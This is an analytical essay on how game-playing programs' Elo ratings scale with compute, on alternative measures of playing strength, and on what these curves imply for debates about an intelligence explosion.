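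There is better evidence that the curves follow a regular pattern across board sizes. Jones fitted his formula to the smaller boards and used it to predict the curves for the larger ones, and the error shrank rapidly as he added more boards to the fit. This tests whether the same shape recurs at different sizes. An S-shaped curve that shifted in the same way from board to board could also pass the test.

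More search during play also gave S-shaped curves. For a fixed network on the 9×9 board, the rating rose and then levelled off as the search grew from 1 to 512 nodes. A tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in search. If that increase in training compute adds 510 points, a 15-fold increase in search adds the same, so a tenfold increase in search adds about 430 points in the rising part of the curve.

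### Connect Four, Pentago and networks that got worse

In 2022, Neumann and Gros measured a slope of 220 points for Connect Four and Pentago, which is less than half the slope for Hex, and they don't know why. They kept the number of layers in their networks fixed and changed only the width, whereas Jones increased both, so the difference could come from the networks as much as from the games.

They also plotted ratings against network size after 10,000 training steps. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 350 points in both games. Shorter training also gave straight lines, but they were less steep, so a comparison of slopes has to account for how long the networks were trained.

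Neumann and Gros's Connect Four result passed a good test of whether it depended on the pool of opponents. They made weaker versions of a program that solves the game by adding controlled amounts of randomness to its moves. These versions ranged from perfect to random play, so every network had some opponents near its own level. When they rated the networks only by their games against the solvers, ratings rose with network size at almost the same rate as before. The slope against compute was also similar when they averaged six training runs for each network size instead of picking the luckiest ones.

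In both games the curve flattens near perfect play, and the fits leave out the networks beyond that point. The Connect Four cut-off has independent support, because the excluded networks were within 10 Elo points of the perfect solver. In Pentago, the benchmark was a strong program that played perfectly only for the first part of the game, and the cut-off is where the trend breaks. Leaving out the points where a curve bends makes it look straighter, so the Pentago result is slightly weaker evidence.

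Larger networks also take more compute to run, so when Neumann and Gros gave every Connect Four network the same compute per move, the larger ones could search fewer positions. Ratings still rose with size at first, but the trend broke down for the large networks. When every network had more compute per move, the trend continued to larger sizes.

In Oware, larger networks eventually played worse, and Neumann and Gros found the same reversal in checkers in 2024. Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the ones that showed the reversal hadn't reached perfect play. A larger network can represent every strategy that a smaller one can, so the training must be causing the decline.

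Their first explanation was the input format, since Oware networks receive counts of seeds instead of the yes-or-no values used for the other games. The 2024 study suggests forgetting instead. In Oware and checkers, players keep removing pieces, and many games therefore end in the same few nearly empty positions, which the networks see very often. The largest Oware network improved at judging early positions and then got worse late in training, while its judgment of endings kept improving. Neumann and Gros suggest that networks are less likely to forget endings because the outcomes are nearly settled, whereas the value of an opening position shifts as the players improve. They haven't confirmed this mechanism, and simply removing late positions from the training data doesn't solve the problem.

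The plot of Oware ratings against compute doesn't show this failure. It follows a straight line over several powers of ten, but the line uses only the best ratings, so it leaves out the large networks that played badly. A line drawn this way can flatten but never fall. It shows what a researcher could achieve by choosing the right network, but not how often simply building a bigger one fails.

The newest curves come from language models, and the pooled ones in *When Agents Slow Down* bend downwards. Rating lists of language models that play chess, like the one in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, are harder to use here because they include models from different companies. Differences in training data and methods would affect the slope, just as better software does in the historical record of chess programs.

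### How to tell a line from a gentle curve

Laskos's rule for Komodo gives a curve that is easily mistaken for a straight line. Over the first six doublings of compute, a factor of 64, the gain per doubling falls by half. Yet a straight line fitted to the seven ratings from zero to six doublings has an R² of 0.986 and is off by at most about 28 Elo points, too little to detect with a few dozen games per match. After 12 doublings, however, the line predicts a gain of 956 points, which is above the ceiling the rule implies, while the rule predicts 670.

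R² mainly compares the scatter around the line with the total rise. A straight line fitted to any steadily rising curve has a high R² if the rise is large and the measurements are precise. A more informative test is whether the points miss the line by more than measurement error would explain, and whether the misses form a pattern, such as points below the line at both ends and above it in the middle.

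A bend is much easier to detect over a longer range of compute. If the slope changes at a steady rate, the distance between the curve and the best straight line grows with the square of the range, so doubling the number of powers of ten makes that distance four times as large. The error in each rating needn't grow nearly as much. Playing more games also helps, but more slowly. If there were no draws, a researcher would need about 10,000 games in each of two matches to tell a 100-point gain at one doubling of compute from a 90-point gain at the next.

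Even when a curve clearly bends, several formulas may fit it equally well. In *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, Laskos fitted one set of results with a one-parameter formula and got a correlation of 0.96. A seven-parameter formula reached 0.99, but a closer fit is expected with more parameters. The margins of error were about 55 points, so he asked for more games. Aaron Becker found that ratings seemed to rise with the logarithm of depth, though he called this "hardly a rigorous test". If he was right, going from 5 plies to 10 would gain about as much as going from 10 to 20. At a factor of four per ply, the first step multiplies compute by about a thousand and the second by about a million, so a plot of Elo against log compute would flatten markedly.

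In *Doubling of time control*, a contributor called Ajedrecista fitted a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. The first two doublings gained 144 and 133 points. He converted the accumulated gains into expected scores before fitting, so the curve describes scores rather than ratings. Near the top, a large rating gain becomes a tiny change in score, so a fit to scores gives little weight to errors there that would be obvious on an Elo plot.

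A fair comparison would fit a straight line, a line with a steady bend and a curve with a ceiling to the same ratings, then compare how well they predict the actual game results, allowing for correlated errors among ratings from the same pool. Adding adjustable numbers to a curve never worsens its best fit, so the researcher needs either a penalty for the extra numbers or, better, a prediction test. One could hide the programs with the most compute, fit each curve to the rest and see which comes closest to the hidden results. In a game with a known ceiling, the hidden programs should be well below perfect play, since otherwise the straight line would lose simply because ratings can't rise past that ceiling.

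For Hex, this would mean fitting the lower two or three powers of ten of the rise on the 9×9 board and predicting the next half power of ten. Jones published his code, models and data, and so did Neumann and Gros, so someone could run the test on all three games without training new networks.

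## Measures of playing strength that do not come from win rates

Even if a straight line of Elo against log compute predicted the results of the strongest programs, it would only describe who wins. A measure calculated from the moves is the most direct check on the Elo scale, because it needs no link function, pool of opponents or rule for counting draws. If a program's moves kept improving at a steady pace while its Elo gains shrank, the bend in the line would probably come from the rating scale, but if both slowed, it would probably reflect a real slowdown in skill.

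Each of these measures also has its own scale. If every tenfold increase in compute halves a program's error rate, each increase removes the same proportion of the remaining mistakes but a smaller number of them, and steady progress could be defined by either the proportion or the number. Another measure can therefore show how much the shape of a curve depends on the Elo scale, but not which shape is correct.

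### Pawns lost per move

Chess programs express the value of a position in pawns. A researcher can measure the quality of a move by having a strong program compare it with the best move available. The average difference over many moves is the player's average loss. A simpler measure is agreement, the share of the player's moves that match the program's choice.

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) calculated both for games between human players of nearly equal rating, using the chess program Rybka 3 to evaluate the play. These are some of their results for 2006 to 2009.

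| Players' Elo rating | Agreement with Rybka | Average loss per move (adjusted pawns) |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2100 | 47.7% | 0.102 |
| 1800 | 45.4% | 0.122 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

The losses are in adjusted pawns because people play less precisely when one side is ahead. Regan, Macieja and Haworth found in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that the average loss nearly doubles when the player to move is about half a pawn ahead. Regan and Haworth therefore give differences between moves less weight the further the position is from equality.

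Agreement is a weaker measure than average loss. Haworth, Biswas and Regan point out in *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment* that it treats a tiny inaccuracy and a losing blunder alike, and counts a different but equally good move as a miss. It also rises when a player has only one legal move, although playing that move takes no skill. Average loss avoids some of these problems, but it still depends on how difficult the positions are, so a player in quiet games will lose less per move than an equally skilled player in complicated ones.

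### Turning moves into a rating

Regan and Haworth deal with difficulty by considering all the moves a player could have chosen. In their model, a player's chance of choosing a move depends on its adjusted loss, δ, and on two numbers that describe the player: s, the sensitivity to small differences, and c, the consistency in avoiding large mistakes. If p₀ is the chance of choosing the best move, the chance of choosing another move is

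p = p₀^(1/y), where y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

The chances of all the moves must add up to 1, which fixes p₀. A lower s or a higher c generally describes a stronger player.

Suppose a position has only two reasonable moves, and one is 0.1 adjusted pawns worse. With values fitted to each group, the model predicts that players rated 2700 choose the better move 69% of the time and players rated 1600 choose it 64% of the time. If the difference is a full adjusted pawn, the model predicts that the stronger players choose the worse move 7% of the time and the weaker players 18%. Modest differences in individual decisions, repeated over a whole game, can therefore produce large rating gaps.

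To rate a player, Regan and colleagues find the values of s and c that best fit the player's moves. They then calculate the loss that a player with those values would have on a fixed set of positions from world championship games, and convert it to an Elo number:

intrinsic rating = 3571 − 15,413 × expected loss per move

The fixed set of positions makes the ratings of players with different styles easier to compare. FIDE uses Regan's system to look for cheating, according to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026).

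Intrinsic ratings also provide a check on drift. Regan and Haworth compared players with the same rating in 1976–79, 1991–94 and 2006–09. Players rated 2500 lost 0.068, 0.069 and 0.071 adjusted pawns per move in the three periods. At the four rating levels with data from all three, the average loss changed by at most 0.005, and not always in the same direction. Regan and Haworth concluded that there had been little or no inflation. By their formula, a change of 0.005 corresponds to 77 Elo points, so this evidence can't rule out a small drift. In the forum thread *"Intrinsic Chess Ratings" by Regan, Haworth*, Regan later argued more narrowly that the data contradict the common claim of 100 to 150 points of inflation since about 1980. The deflation that Sonas found lower down the rating list came mostly after these periods.

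Intrinsic ratings are noisy for single events. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) lists 21 elite tournaments with average Elo ratings between 2751 and 2789. Their intrinsic ratings ranged from 2626 to 2904, but pooling all the moves gave 2742, close to the average Elo rating of 2760.

### Does the error reach zero?

If average loss per move falls linearly as Elo rises, as in the formula for intrinsic ratings, and a program's Elo rises linearly with log compute, then its average loss drops by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. The loss must reach zero at a finite amount of compute, when the program's rating is 3571, so the line cannot continue past that rating.

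In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post about AlphaZero, Regan defends an Elo ceiling of 3500 to 3600. He reports that straight-line fits of Elo against players' errors have an R² above 0.995, and he thinks even weaker players' games determine the ceiling well. He also assumes that a slightly randomised version of a champion program could score 10–15% against any opponent. For a program rated 3226, as Stockfish was on the list he used, that implies a ceiling between about 3530 and 3610.

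A close fit to human games is weak evidence for the ceiling, because a different curve fits about equally well. Regan and colleagues based their formula on six rating levels from 2200 to 2700. A straight line fitted to those six points has an R² of 0.992, and a curve in which every 100 Elo points reduce the loss by about 9% has an R² of 0.993. The line and the curve agree for human masters but give very different predictions for programs. The table assumes that a program gains 200 Elo points with each tenfold increase in compute.

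| Compute | Elo rating | Loss per move, straight line | Loss per move, constant proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2700 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 2900 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 3100 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 3300 | 0.018 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 3500 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

The straight line fits slightly better in Regan and Haworth's wider data, which go down to players rated 1600, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.97. But they warn that some points at the lower end are anomalous. The data also provide no direct evidence about play above 2700.

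The post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* quotes a rating of 3745 for Stockfish 14 on CCRL's list for fast games. Regan considers CCRL ratings less faithful to the human scale, so this rating doesn't refute his ceiling. But it means a researcher can't simply convert a program's published Elo rating into a loss per move.

These fits come from human games, so they have no compute axis. Plotting programs' average loss against their compute would be a better test than extrapolating from people, but it requires a good enough judge of their play.

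### The problem of the judge

The dispute over using chess programs to judge moves began in 2006, when Guid and Bratko used the program Crafty, searching 12 plies ahead, to analyse world champions' title matches. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss per move, measured as the difference between Crafty's evaluations of its preferred move and the move played.

Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that this measures how much a champion plays like Crafty. Crafty would score as perfect, and stronger programs might rank below weaker ones because they disagree with it more often. His example was a crushing bishop move by Garry Kasparov that Crafty scored as a mistake worth more than two pawns. He also argued that in a drawn position every move that keeps the draw is equally good against a perfect opponent, so the best choice depends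 on which mistakes a particular opponent is likely to make.

Guid and Bratko replied that a weak judge can still rank players correctly. Suppose three players find the best move in 90%, 80% and 70% of positions, and the judge finds it in 70%. Whoever misses the best move picks one of ten inferior moves at random. The judge will then agree with the players in 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% of positions, which understates how often each player finds the best move but keeps them in the right order.

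This argument assumes that the judge and the players make independent mistakes. If the weakest player made exactly the same mistakes as the judge, that player would agree with the judge in every position and rank first. This is unlikely for a human champion, but it is a serious concern for programs whose methods or training are similar to the judge's.

Later tests supported Guid and Bratko's ranking of the champions. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, they repeated the analysis with three stronger programs and again found the clear differences between champions. But Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov, who had similar scores, swapped places, and Bobby Fischer did much better. The size of the losses varied considerably with the program and its search depth. Guid and Bratko also caution that Capablanca tended to play simpler positions, which made a low loss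 easier to achieve.

To check whether a compute curve is straight, a researcher needs the size of each improvement, not only the order. Even with a method that considers all the available moves, the sizes depend on the program judging the moves. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 9+* reports eight intrinsic ratings, ranging from 2660 to 2745, for the men at a Candidates Tournament in Toronto, using four judging programs and two ways of weighting the moves. All eight ratings come from the same games, so luck in the games can't explain the spread.

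The problem is worse at the level of the best programs. Regan had two programs analyse ten games that AlphaZero won against Stockfish.

| Judge | AlphaZero's loss per move | Stockfish's loss per move | Agreement with AlphaZero | Agreement with Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo 11.2 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| Stockfish 8 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 57.2% | 72.1% |

AlphaZero's advantage in average loss almost disappears when Stockfish is the judge. The program that lost all ten games even scores higher on agreement, whichever judge is used. Ten selected games are too few to compare the players' strength, but they show how much the choice of judge matters. Regan also says his method seems to lose resolution above a rating of about 3100.

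Judging a program's moves by running the same program with more search creates another artifact. As the program's search approaches the judge's, the two choose the same moves and the measured loss falls to zero, even if both are still far from perfect. A curve of loss against compute would bend near the judge's level. Changing the judge's search depth would reveal the artifact, because the bend would move.

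### Counting mistakes where the answer is known

Researchers can avoid the problem of the judge by using positions that computers have solved. Chess endgame tables give the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. In these positions, a mistake is a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used these tables to check moves in about 25 million positions with at most six pieces. Mistakes became rarer as players' ratings rose, though the decline levelled off among the strongest players. The difficulty of the position, measured by the share of legal moves that are mistakes, mattered more than rating. Adding 20 percentage points to that share raised the error rate more than adding 600 Elo points lowered it.

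A raw error rate is hard to interpret because it depends on which positions are chosen, but comparing players on the same positions may still work. Anderson and colleagues found that mistakes fell with rating by about the same proportion at every level of difficulty. If that also held for programs, the ratio of two programs' error rates would not depend much on the choice of positions. In a few common positions, though, stronger players made more mistakes than weaker ones.

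In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) had Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, choose moves in millions of endgame positions at several amounts of compute. The table gives mistakes per million positions for the program's strong network. "Pawn endings" have a king and a pawn on each side.

| Search steps per move | Pawn endings, won positions | Pawn endings, drawn positions | Queen against rook, won positions |
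|---|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 4,390 | 4,450 | 1,530 |
| 400 | 102 | 62 | 14 |
| 800 | 33 | 15 | 4 |
| 1,600 | 15 | 3 | 0 |

The simple model in which one decisive mistake settles the game converts these results to Elo. In won pawn endings, going from the network alone to 400 steps adds about 75 points per doubling of compute, if the network alone counts as one step. The next two doublings, to 800 and 1,600 steps, add about 195 and 140 points. In drawn positions, the gains are about 85, 245 and 265. The gain per doubling is therefore far from constant. At the last doubling it shrinks in won endings but grows slightly in drawn positions, though only about five mistakes remain in the drawn positions by 1,600 steps.

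Simple endgames are a poor guide to whole games, because a search can often see all the way to checkmate in a simple endgame, which removes some mistakes completely. It rarely can in the middle of a game. Some mistakes also persisted, and in one position Leela found a winning move only after about 12,000 steps.

Endgame errors also track Elo poorly. Haque and colleagues compared the strong network, rated 3062 in games between Leela's own versions, with an early one rated 1717. In pawn endings without search, the strong network made 23 times fewer mistakes. Under the simple model, that corresponds to a gap of about 540 points, but their ratings differ by 1345. Ratings from self-play may exaggerate the gap, and the strong network may also have improved more in other parts of the game.

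Endgame error rates also call for caution, because which program makes fewer mistakes can depend on the type of endgame. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) set both programs to a nominal rating of 2850 and tested them without search. In won endings with a rook on each side, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.63% of positions and Leela in 0.23%. In won endings with a queen against a pawn, Stockfish did better, with 0.46% against 0.82%. A curve based on one type of endgame could therefore have a very different slope from one based on another.

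Connect Four allows the same test over a complete game. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) uses public tables that give the correct result for all of the game's roughly 4.5 trillion positions. Researchers still have to decide what counts as a mistake. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) holds programs to a stricter standard than preserving a win or a draw, using a solver that also distinguishes between moves leading to the same result.

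One measure of a program's mistakes can also improve while another barely changes. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) added the solver's answers to an AlphaZero program's training for Connect Four. On average, the first mistake came 5.3 moves into the game instead of 0.9, but the longest run of correct moves stayed at about 17.

Jones, and separately Neumann and Gros, calculated Elo ratings from games against perfect opponents. Counting the programs' mistakes in those games would instead give an exact error curve over several powers of ten in compute.

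### Handicap stones and points in Go

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. The number of stones needed to make the game even measures the gap in skill, and amateur ranks are meant to be one stone apart.

One stone is worth more Elo points between strong players than between weak ones. In the formula that the European Go Federation adopted in 2021, neighbouring amateur ranks are 100 points apart, and if R is the stronger player's rating and r the weaker player's, the odds in an even game are

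odds = ((3300 − r)/(3300 − R))^7

The last column converts these odds to the usual Elo scale. Weaker players hold kyu ranks, which count down to 1 as they improve, and stronger players hold dan ranks, which count up.

| Players | Federation ratings | Stronger player's expected score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kyu v 10 kyu | 1200 v 1100 | 58% | 57 |
| 2 dan v 1 dan | 2200 v 2100 | 65% | 106 |
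| 7 dan v 6 dan | 2700 v 2600 | 75% | 187 |

Strong players make fewer large errors, so the same lead is harder to overturn against them. If a program gained one stone with each tenfold increase in compute, its strength plotted against log compute would therefore be a straight line in stones but would curve upward in Elo.

Thompson, Ge and Manso's historical line for Go is close to such a plot because it uses the federation's scale. It rises about two and a half ranks per tenfold increase in compute. By the formula above, that rise equals about 145 Elo points starting from 10 kyu and 280 starting from 1 dan, so their straight line in ranks would curve upwards if plotted in Elo.

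Handicap stones are a coarse measure of strength. Handicap games are also unusual because the stronger player starts from a losing position and has to provoke mistakes, so a program trained only on even games may play them badly.

In Go, points lost per move are a finer measure. A program such as KataGo can predict the final margin of a game, so a researcher can calculate how many points a player loses with each move. The rules of Go define the point, whereas the pawn unit in a chess program's evaluations depends on how its developers scaled it. But the predicted margin still depends on the program used, and a player who is well ahead may sensibly give up a few points to make the win safer.

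Some Go endgames split into separate parts that can be solved mathematically, so moves in them can be checked exactly. Perfect play in the opening and middle game is unknown (University of Alberta, 2024). *Analysing KataGo* (2024) uses an exact solver to measure how KataGo's error rate in such endgames changes with more search compute, though this covers only a late phase of the game.

### Time odds

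Another way to compare two programs is to give the weaker program more thinking time until each scores 50%. The ratio of their thinking times is the time odds. A program that needs four times as long to score 50% is two doublings of thinking time behind.

This method still uses game results, but it avoids most problems with the Elo scale because it only needs an even score of 50%, which means the same thing under any link function and at any draw rate. The match format can still affect the result if one program handles certain openings better.

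Time odds and Elo can measure the same progress very differently. Suppose a new version of Komodo always plays as well as the old one does with twice the time. By Laskos's rule for Komodo, the Elo value of that improvement shrinks by more than half between one second and three minutes per move, while the time odds stay at 2 to 1. The same effect could explain some of the decline in Stockfish's gains at longer time limits.

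But time odds can't show whether compute has diminishing returns. A program given twice as much time as its own copy is always exactly one doubling ahead, however little that helps it win, so plotting one program's strength in time odds against the logarithm of its thinking time would give a straight line by definition.

Time odds are more useful for comparing different sources of improvement. If the exchange rate that Jones found between training compute and search in Hex holds at every level, the Elo curves for training and search must have the same shape and differ only in slope. If the rate changes, at least one curve must bend.

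These measures could also separate the effects of software and hardware in the historical record of chess. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* proposes running an old program on a modern computer. Its author found no such case in the CCRL list, which includes Fritz 5.32 from 1997 but only on a computer of that period.

The method fails if the weaker program, given more time, stops improving before it matches the stronger one. If Komodo has the ceiling that Laskos's rule implies, no amount of extra time would let it match an opponent above that ceiling, so the time odds between them would be infinite.

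## What the straight line can show about returns to intelligence

People who cite the straight line often care less about chess than about whether machines that design better machines would soon leave humans far behind. The sceptical argument runs roughly like this:

1. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of Elo points.
2. Equal gains in Elo are equal gains in skill.
3. Other intellectual work, including AI research, responds to compute as games do.
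4. AI systems that become smarter won't gain compute or better software fast enough to make up for this.
5. So machine intelligence won't grow at an accelerating rate.

The first premise holds only roughly and over limited ranges of compute. Where it fails, the curve usually flattens, which supports the sceptic's case. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that a sixfold speed-up gave Go programs about 260 points in the middle of the range, and that the gain then declined considerably. The other premises are more doubtful.

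Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses game ratings to argue that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing capacity behind it. This is one of his five reasons for doubting that AI will improve itself until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His main evidence comes from Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. He reads their results as showing that exponential growth in compute brought at best linear gains in performance in all five. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

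Thorstad invites critics who dislike these metrics to supply plausible ones that rise exponentially, and says that nobody has. For chess, one candidate is strength, which rises exponentially if Elo rises in a straight line over time. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) calls this measure "ExpElo" and notes that it makes the same predictions as Elo.

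Thorstad could reply that strength is not a plausible measure of intelligence. A chess program rated 3400 is 1,000 times as strong as a master rated 2200, yet the world changed little. That is a good reply to anyone who expects a thousandfold gain on some scale to bring godlike powers. But it relies on the gain's effects on the world, and game results alone can't show that Elo measures intelligence better than strength does.

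Elo ratings are also a poor measure of growth rates. As Thorstad explains, a growth rate usually means a percentage, so going from 1 to 2 units counts the same as going from 2 to 4. Because Elo's zero is arbitrary, a gain from 1000 to 1200 is 20%, but if we add 2000 to every rating, the same gain is under 7%. Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months. An Elo curve can't be used to test that forecast, because "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on the Elo scale.

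### Four curves from one set of programs

Suppose seven programs have ratings that rise by 200 points with every tenfold increase in compute. The last column is based on the assumption that the first decisive mistake settles each game, so the rate of mistakes is inversely proportional to strength.

| Compute | Elo rating | Strength | Score against a program rated 600 | Decisive mistakes per 10,000 moves |
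|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3% | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 3.2 | 9% | 32 |
| 100 | 400 | 10 | 24% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 32 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 100 | 76% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1000 | 316 | 91% | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 1200 | 1,000 | 97% | 0.1 |

The ratings form a straight line against log compute, while the strengths form a curve that keeps getting steeper. The score against the fixed opponent follows an S-curve, with gains of 6, 15, 26, 26, 15 and 6 percentage points. The number of mistakes decays towards zero, and the first tenfold increase removes more of them than all the others combined. Someone could therefore use the same games to argue for steady, accelerating or diminishing returns.

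Whether returns diminish also depends on the horizontal axis. On a linear compute axis, even strength shows diminishing returns here, because it grows only as the square root of compute. At slopes above 400 points per tenfold increase in compute, strength grows faster than compute, so Jones's Hex programs, with a slope of about 510, would show increasing returns on the same plot.

Grace concludes that any progress that slows on one measure accelerates on another. For example, each time a chess program's speed doubles, the number of positions it examines also doubles, while its rating rises by a roughly constant amount. Only a curve that has stopped rising looks the same on every scale. Princeton CITP expected chess programs' ratings to stop rising within a few years of 2018, because the best programs seemed close to perfect play. Stockfish has since gained between 268 and 470 points, depending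 on the time limit.

### The case for log-odds

Princeton CITP argues that Elo is the natural measure of chess skill because chess officials chose it long before the debate about AI and the US federation spaces its classes evenly, 200 points apart. This shows that the scale is convenient for sorting human players, but not that every step between classes is the same amount of skill.

A better defence is that, if the model holds, equal Elo gains multiply a player's odds by the same factor at every level. Equal gains in the score against a fixed opponent don't, and neither do equal cuts in the number of mistakes. This is a good reason to treat log-odds as special, but it applies to strength too. As the essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out, doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against everyone, and zero strength clearly means losing every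 game. So the dispute about whether progress is linear or exponential is about whether to use strength or the logarithm of strength.

Both scales also measure only winning. The essay accepts that being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it, but argues that most work isn't a contest. A program that outscores another in 99.9% of coding contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but it isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at coding. Even in chess, the best programs would practically never lose to a person, which the essay attributes more to avoiding clear mistakes than to finding superhuman moves.

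How much an improvement matters outside the game, and so whether more compute is worth buying, depends on the job. Suppose the programs in the table worked through long tasks in which a single mistake ruins the whole task, and made mistakes at the rates shown. For tasks of 100 steps, the first three tenfold increases in compute would raise the share of tasks completed from 37% to 73%, 90% and 97%, so the returns would diminish from the start. For tasks of 10,000 steps, the programs would complete almost nothing until they had 1,000 units of compute, when they would complete 4%. The next two tenfold increases would raise that to 37% and 73%.

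A reader of the Princeton CITP post argued that we can only rank performance from worse to better, so the growth of any number attached to that ranking is evidence of nothing. Ed Felten, who wrote the post, conceded that this was arguably correct for chess, but said that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images that a system labels wrongly. Grace's example of machine translation suggests that error rates have the same problem. She argues that one more percentage point of accuracy adds much more usefulness at around 90% than at around 30%.

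*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* extends the logarithmic scale to human intelligence. It estimates that the range from three standard deviations below the human average to three above, about 90 IQ points, corresponds to nearly two powers of ten in training compute. But equal IQ steps are themselves a convention. In the classical method, test designers rank people by their scores and then assign numbers so that the results follow a bell curve. A straight line between IQ and log compute would therefore not show that equal steps on either scale are equal steps of intelligence.

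### Steady gains and explosive growth

Even if equal Elo gains were equal gains in intelligence, a constant gain per doubling of compute wouldn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because whether one happens depends on how quickly compute doubles.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a simple illustration. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers were themselves programs running on those computers, the next doubling would take 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months. In symbols, let r be the natural logarithm of computing speed. If research speeds up in proportion to the computers, then

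dr/dt = k × e^r, which gives r = −ln(k × (T − t))

and r goes to infinity at time T. At a slope of 200, a chess program on these computers would gain 60 points with each doubling throughout. Its ratings would stay on a straight line against log compute while the plot against time turned vertical. Changing from Elo to strength wouldn't remove the explosion, because the two would become infinite at the same moment.

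Yudkowsky doesn't offer this as a forecast, and Thorstad gives reasons to expect the loop to slow down that don't rely on Elo. Each improvement in chips has taken more research than the last, so productivity in semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. That decline alone is too slow to stop the loop. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, each doubling needed about 14% more research than the one before, but would make researchers running on the chips twice as fast. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine tenths of a process can become infinitely fast and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster, and chip-making depends on mines, factories and power supplies, which don't speed up just because researchers think faster.

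Compute is also the only input in the sceptical argument, although better software improves programs too. Grace estimates that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that faster hardware may have contributed about half. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, rated about 2700, with Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3202 on an ordinary desktop processor. At the slope Thompson and colleagues found for chess, a gain of 500 points would require more than a hundred times as much compute. The comparison is rough, since the ratings come from different pools and Yudkowsky's figure for the desktop's computing speed, 2.4 billion operations per second, looks like its clock speed. Still, a curve for one unchanged program doesn't show how much an AI could gain by rewriting its own software.

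Yudkowsky lists the chess line among about a dozen observations that point in different directions. For example, Intel's research spending rose exponentially, but the speed of its chips rose exponentially too, and faster. He concludes that no single law covers the returns on investment in intelligence. His main counterexample is human evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and evolution doesn't seem to have needed ten times as long for each further step.

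This counterexample concerns the evolution of general intelligence, a much broader ability than chess, but there is no scale for measuring it. Nobody can tell whether the steps from one human ancestor to the next were equal, and so whether the gains were linear. Yudkowsky also thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from better "algorithms" in the brain rather than its size, which makes the case weak evidence about hardware.

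Grace suggests that to predict whether self-improvement would accelerate, we should probably measure the output in the same units as the input. For AI research, that would mean measuring how much faster a system could make its next improvement after completing the last one. Chess programs don't do research, so we can't learn this from their ratings.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In language models, the choice of metric can have the opposite effect and make gradual progress look like a leap. Researchers have reported "emergent" abilities, which are nearly absent in smaller models and then improve sharply in larger ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. For example, a common method gives credit for a sum only if every digit is right. When the three used measures that give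 partial credit, the improvement looked much smoother.

Suppose, for example, that each tenfold increase in compute halves a model's chance of getting a token wrong, and that an answer consists of ten tokens with independent errors.

| Compute | Wrong tokens | Answers entirely correct | Gain in log-odds of a correct answer, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.6% | – |
| 10 | 20% | 11% | 518 |
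| 100 | 10% | 35% | 259 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 178 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 78% | 147 |

The error rate per token falls at a constant pace. The share of correct answers is close to zero at first and then rises sharply. The last column converts that share to the Elo scale, where the same progress shows steeply diminishing returns. Converting to log-odds therefore turns this kind of progress into a straight line only once errors are rare, when each halving of the error rate adds about 120 points.

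One reply to Schaeffer and his colleagues is that the strict metric may be the one that matters. A bank can't use a sum with only nine of its ten digits correct, so for the bank the ability did arrive suddenly. A smoother measure can still help to predict when the ability will arrive. Their explanation also applies only where scores with partial credit rise gradually. If small models made no progress on any measure and larger ones did, changing the metric would not remove the jump.

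Thorstad treats emergence as real but doubts that it helps the case for an intelligence explosion. He says that a sudden leap could in theory take AI a long way, but that someone would have to show why such leaps are likely.

### An Elo-like scale for language models

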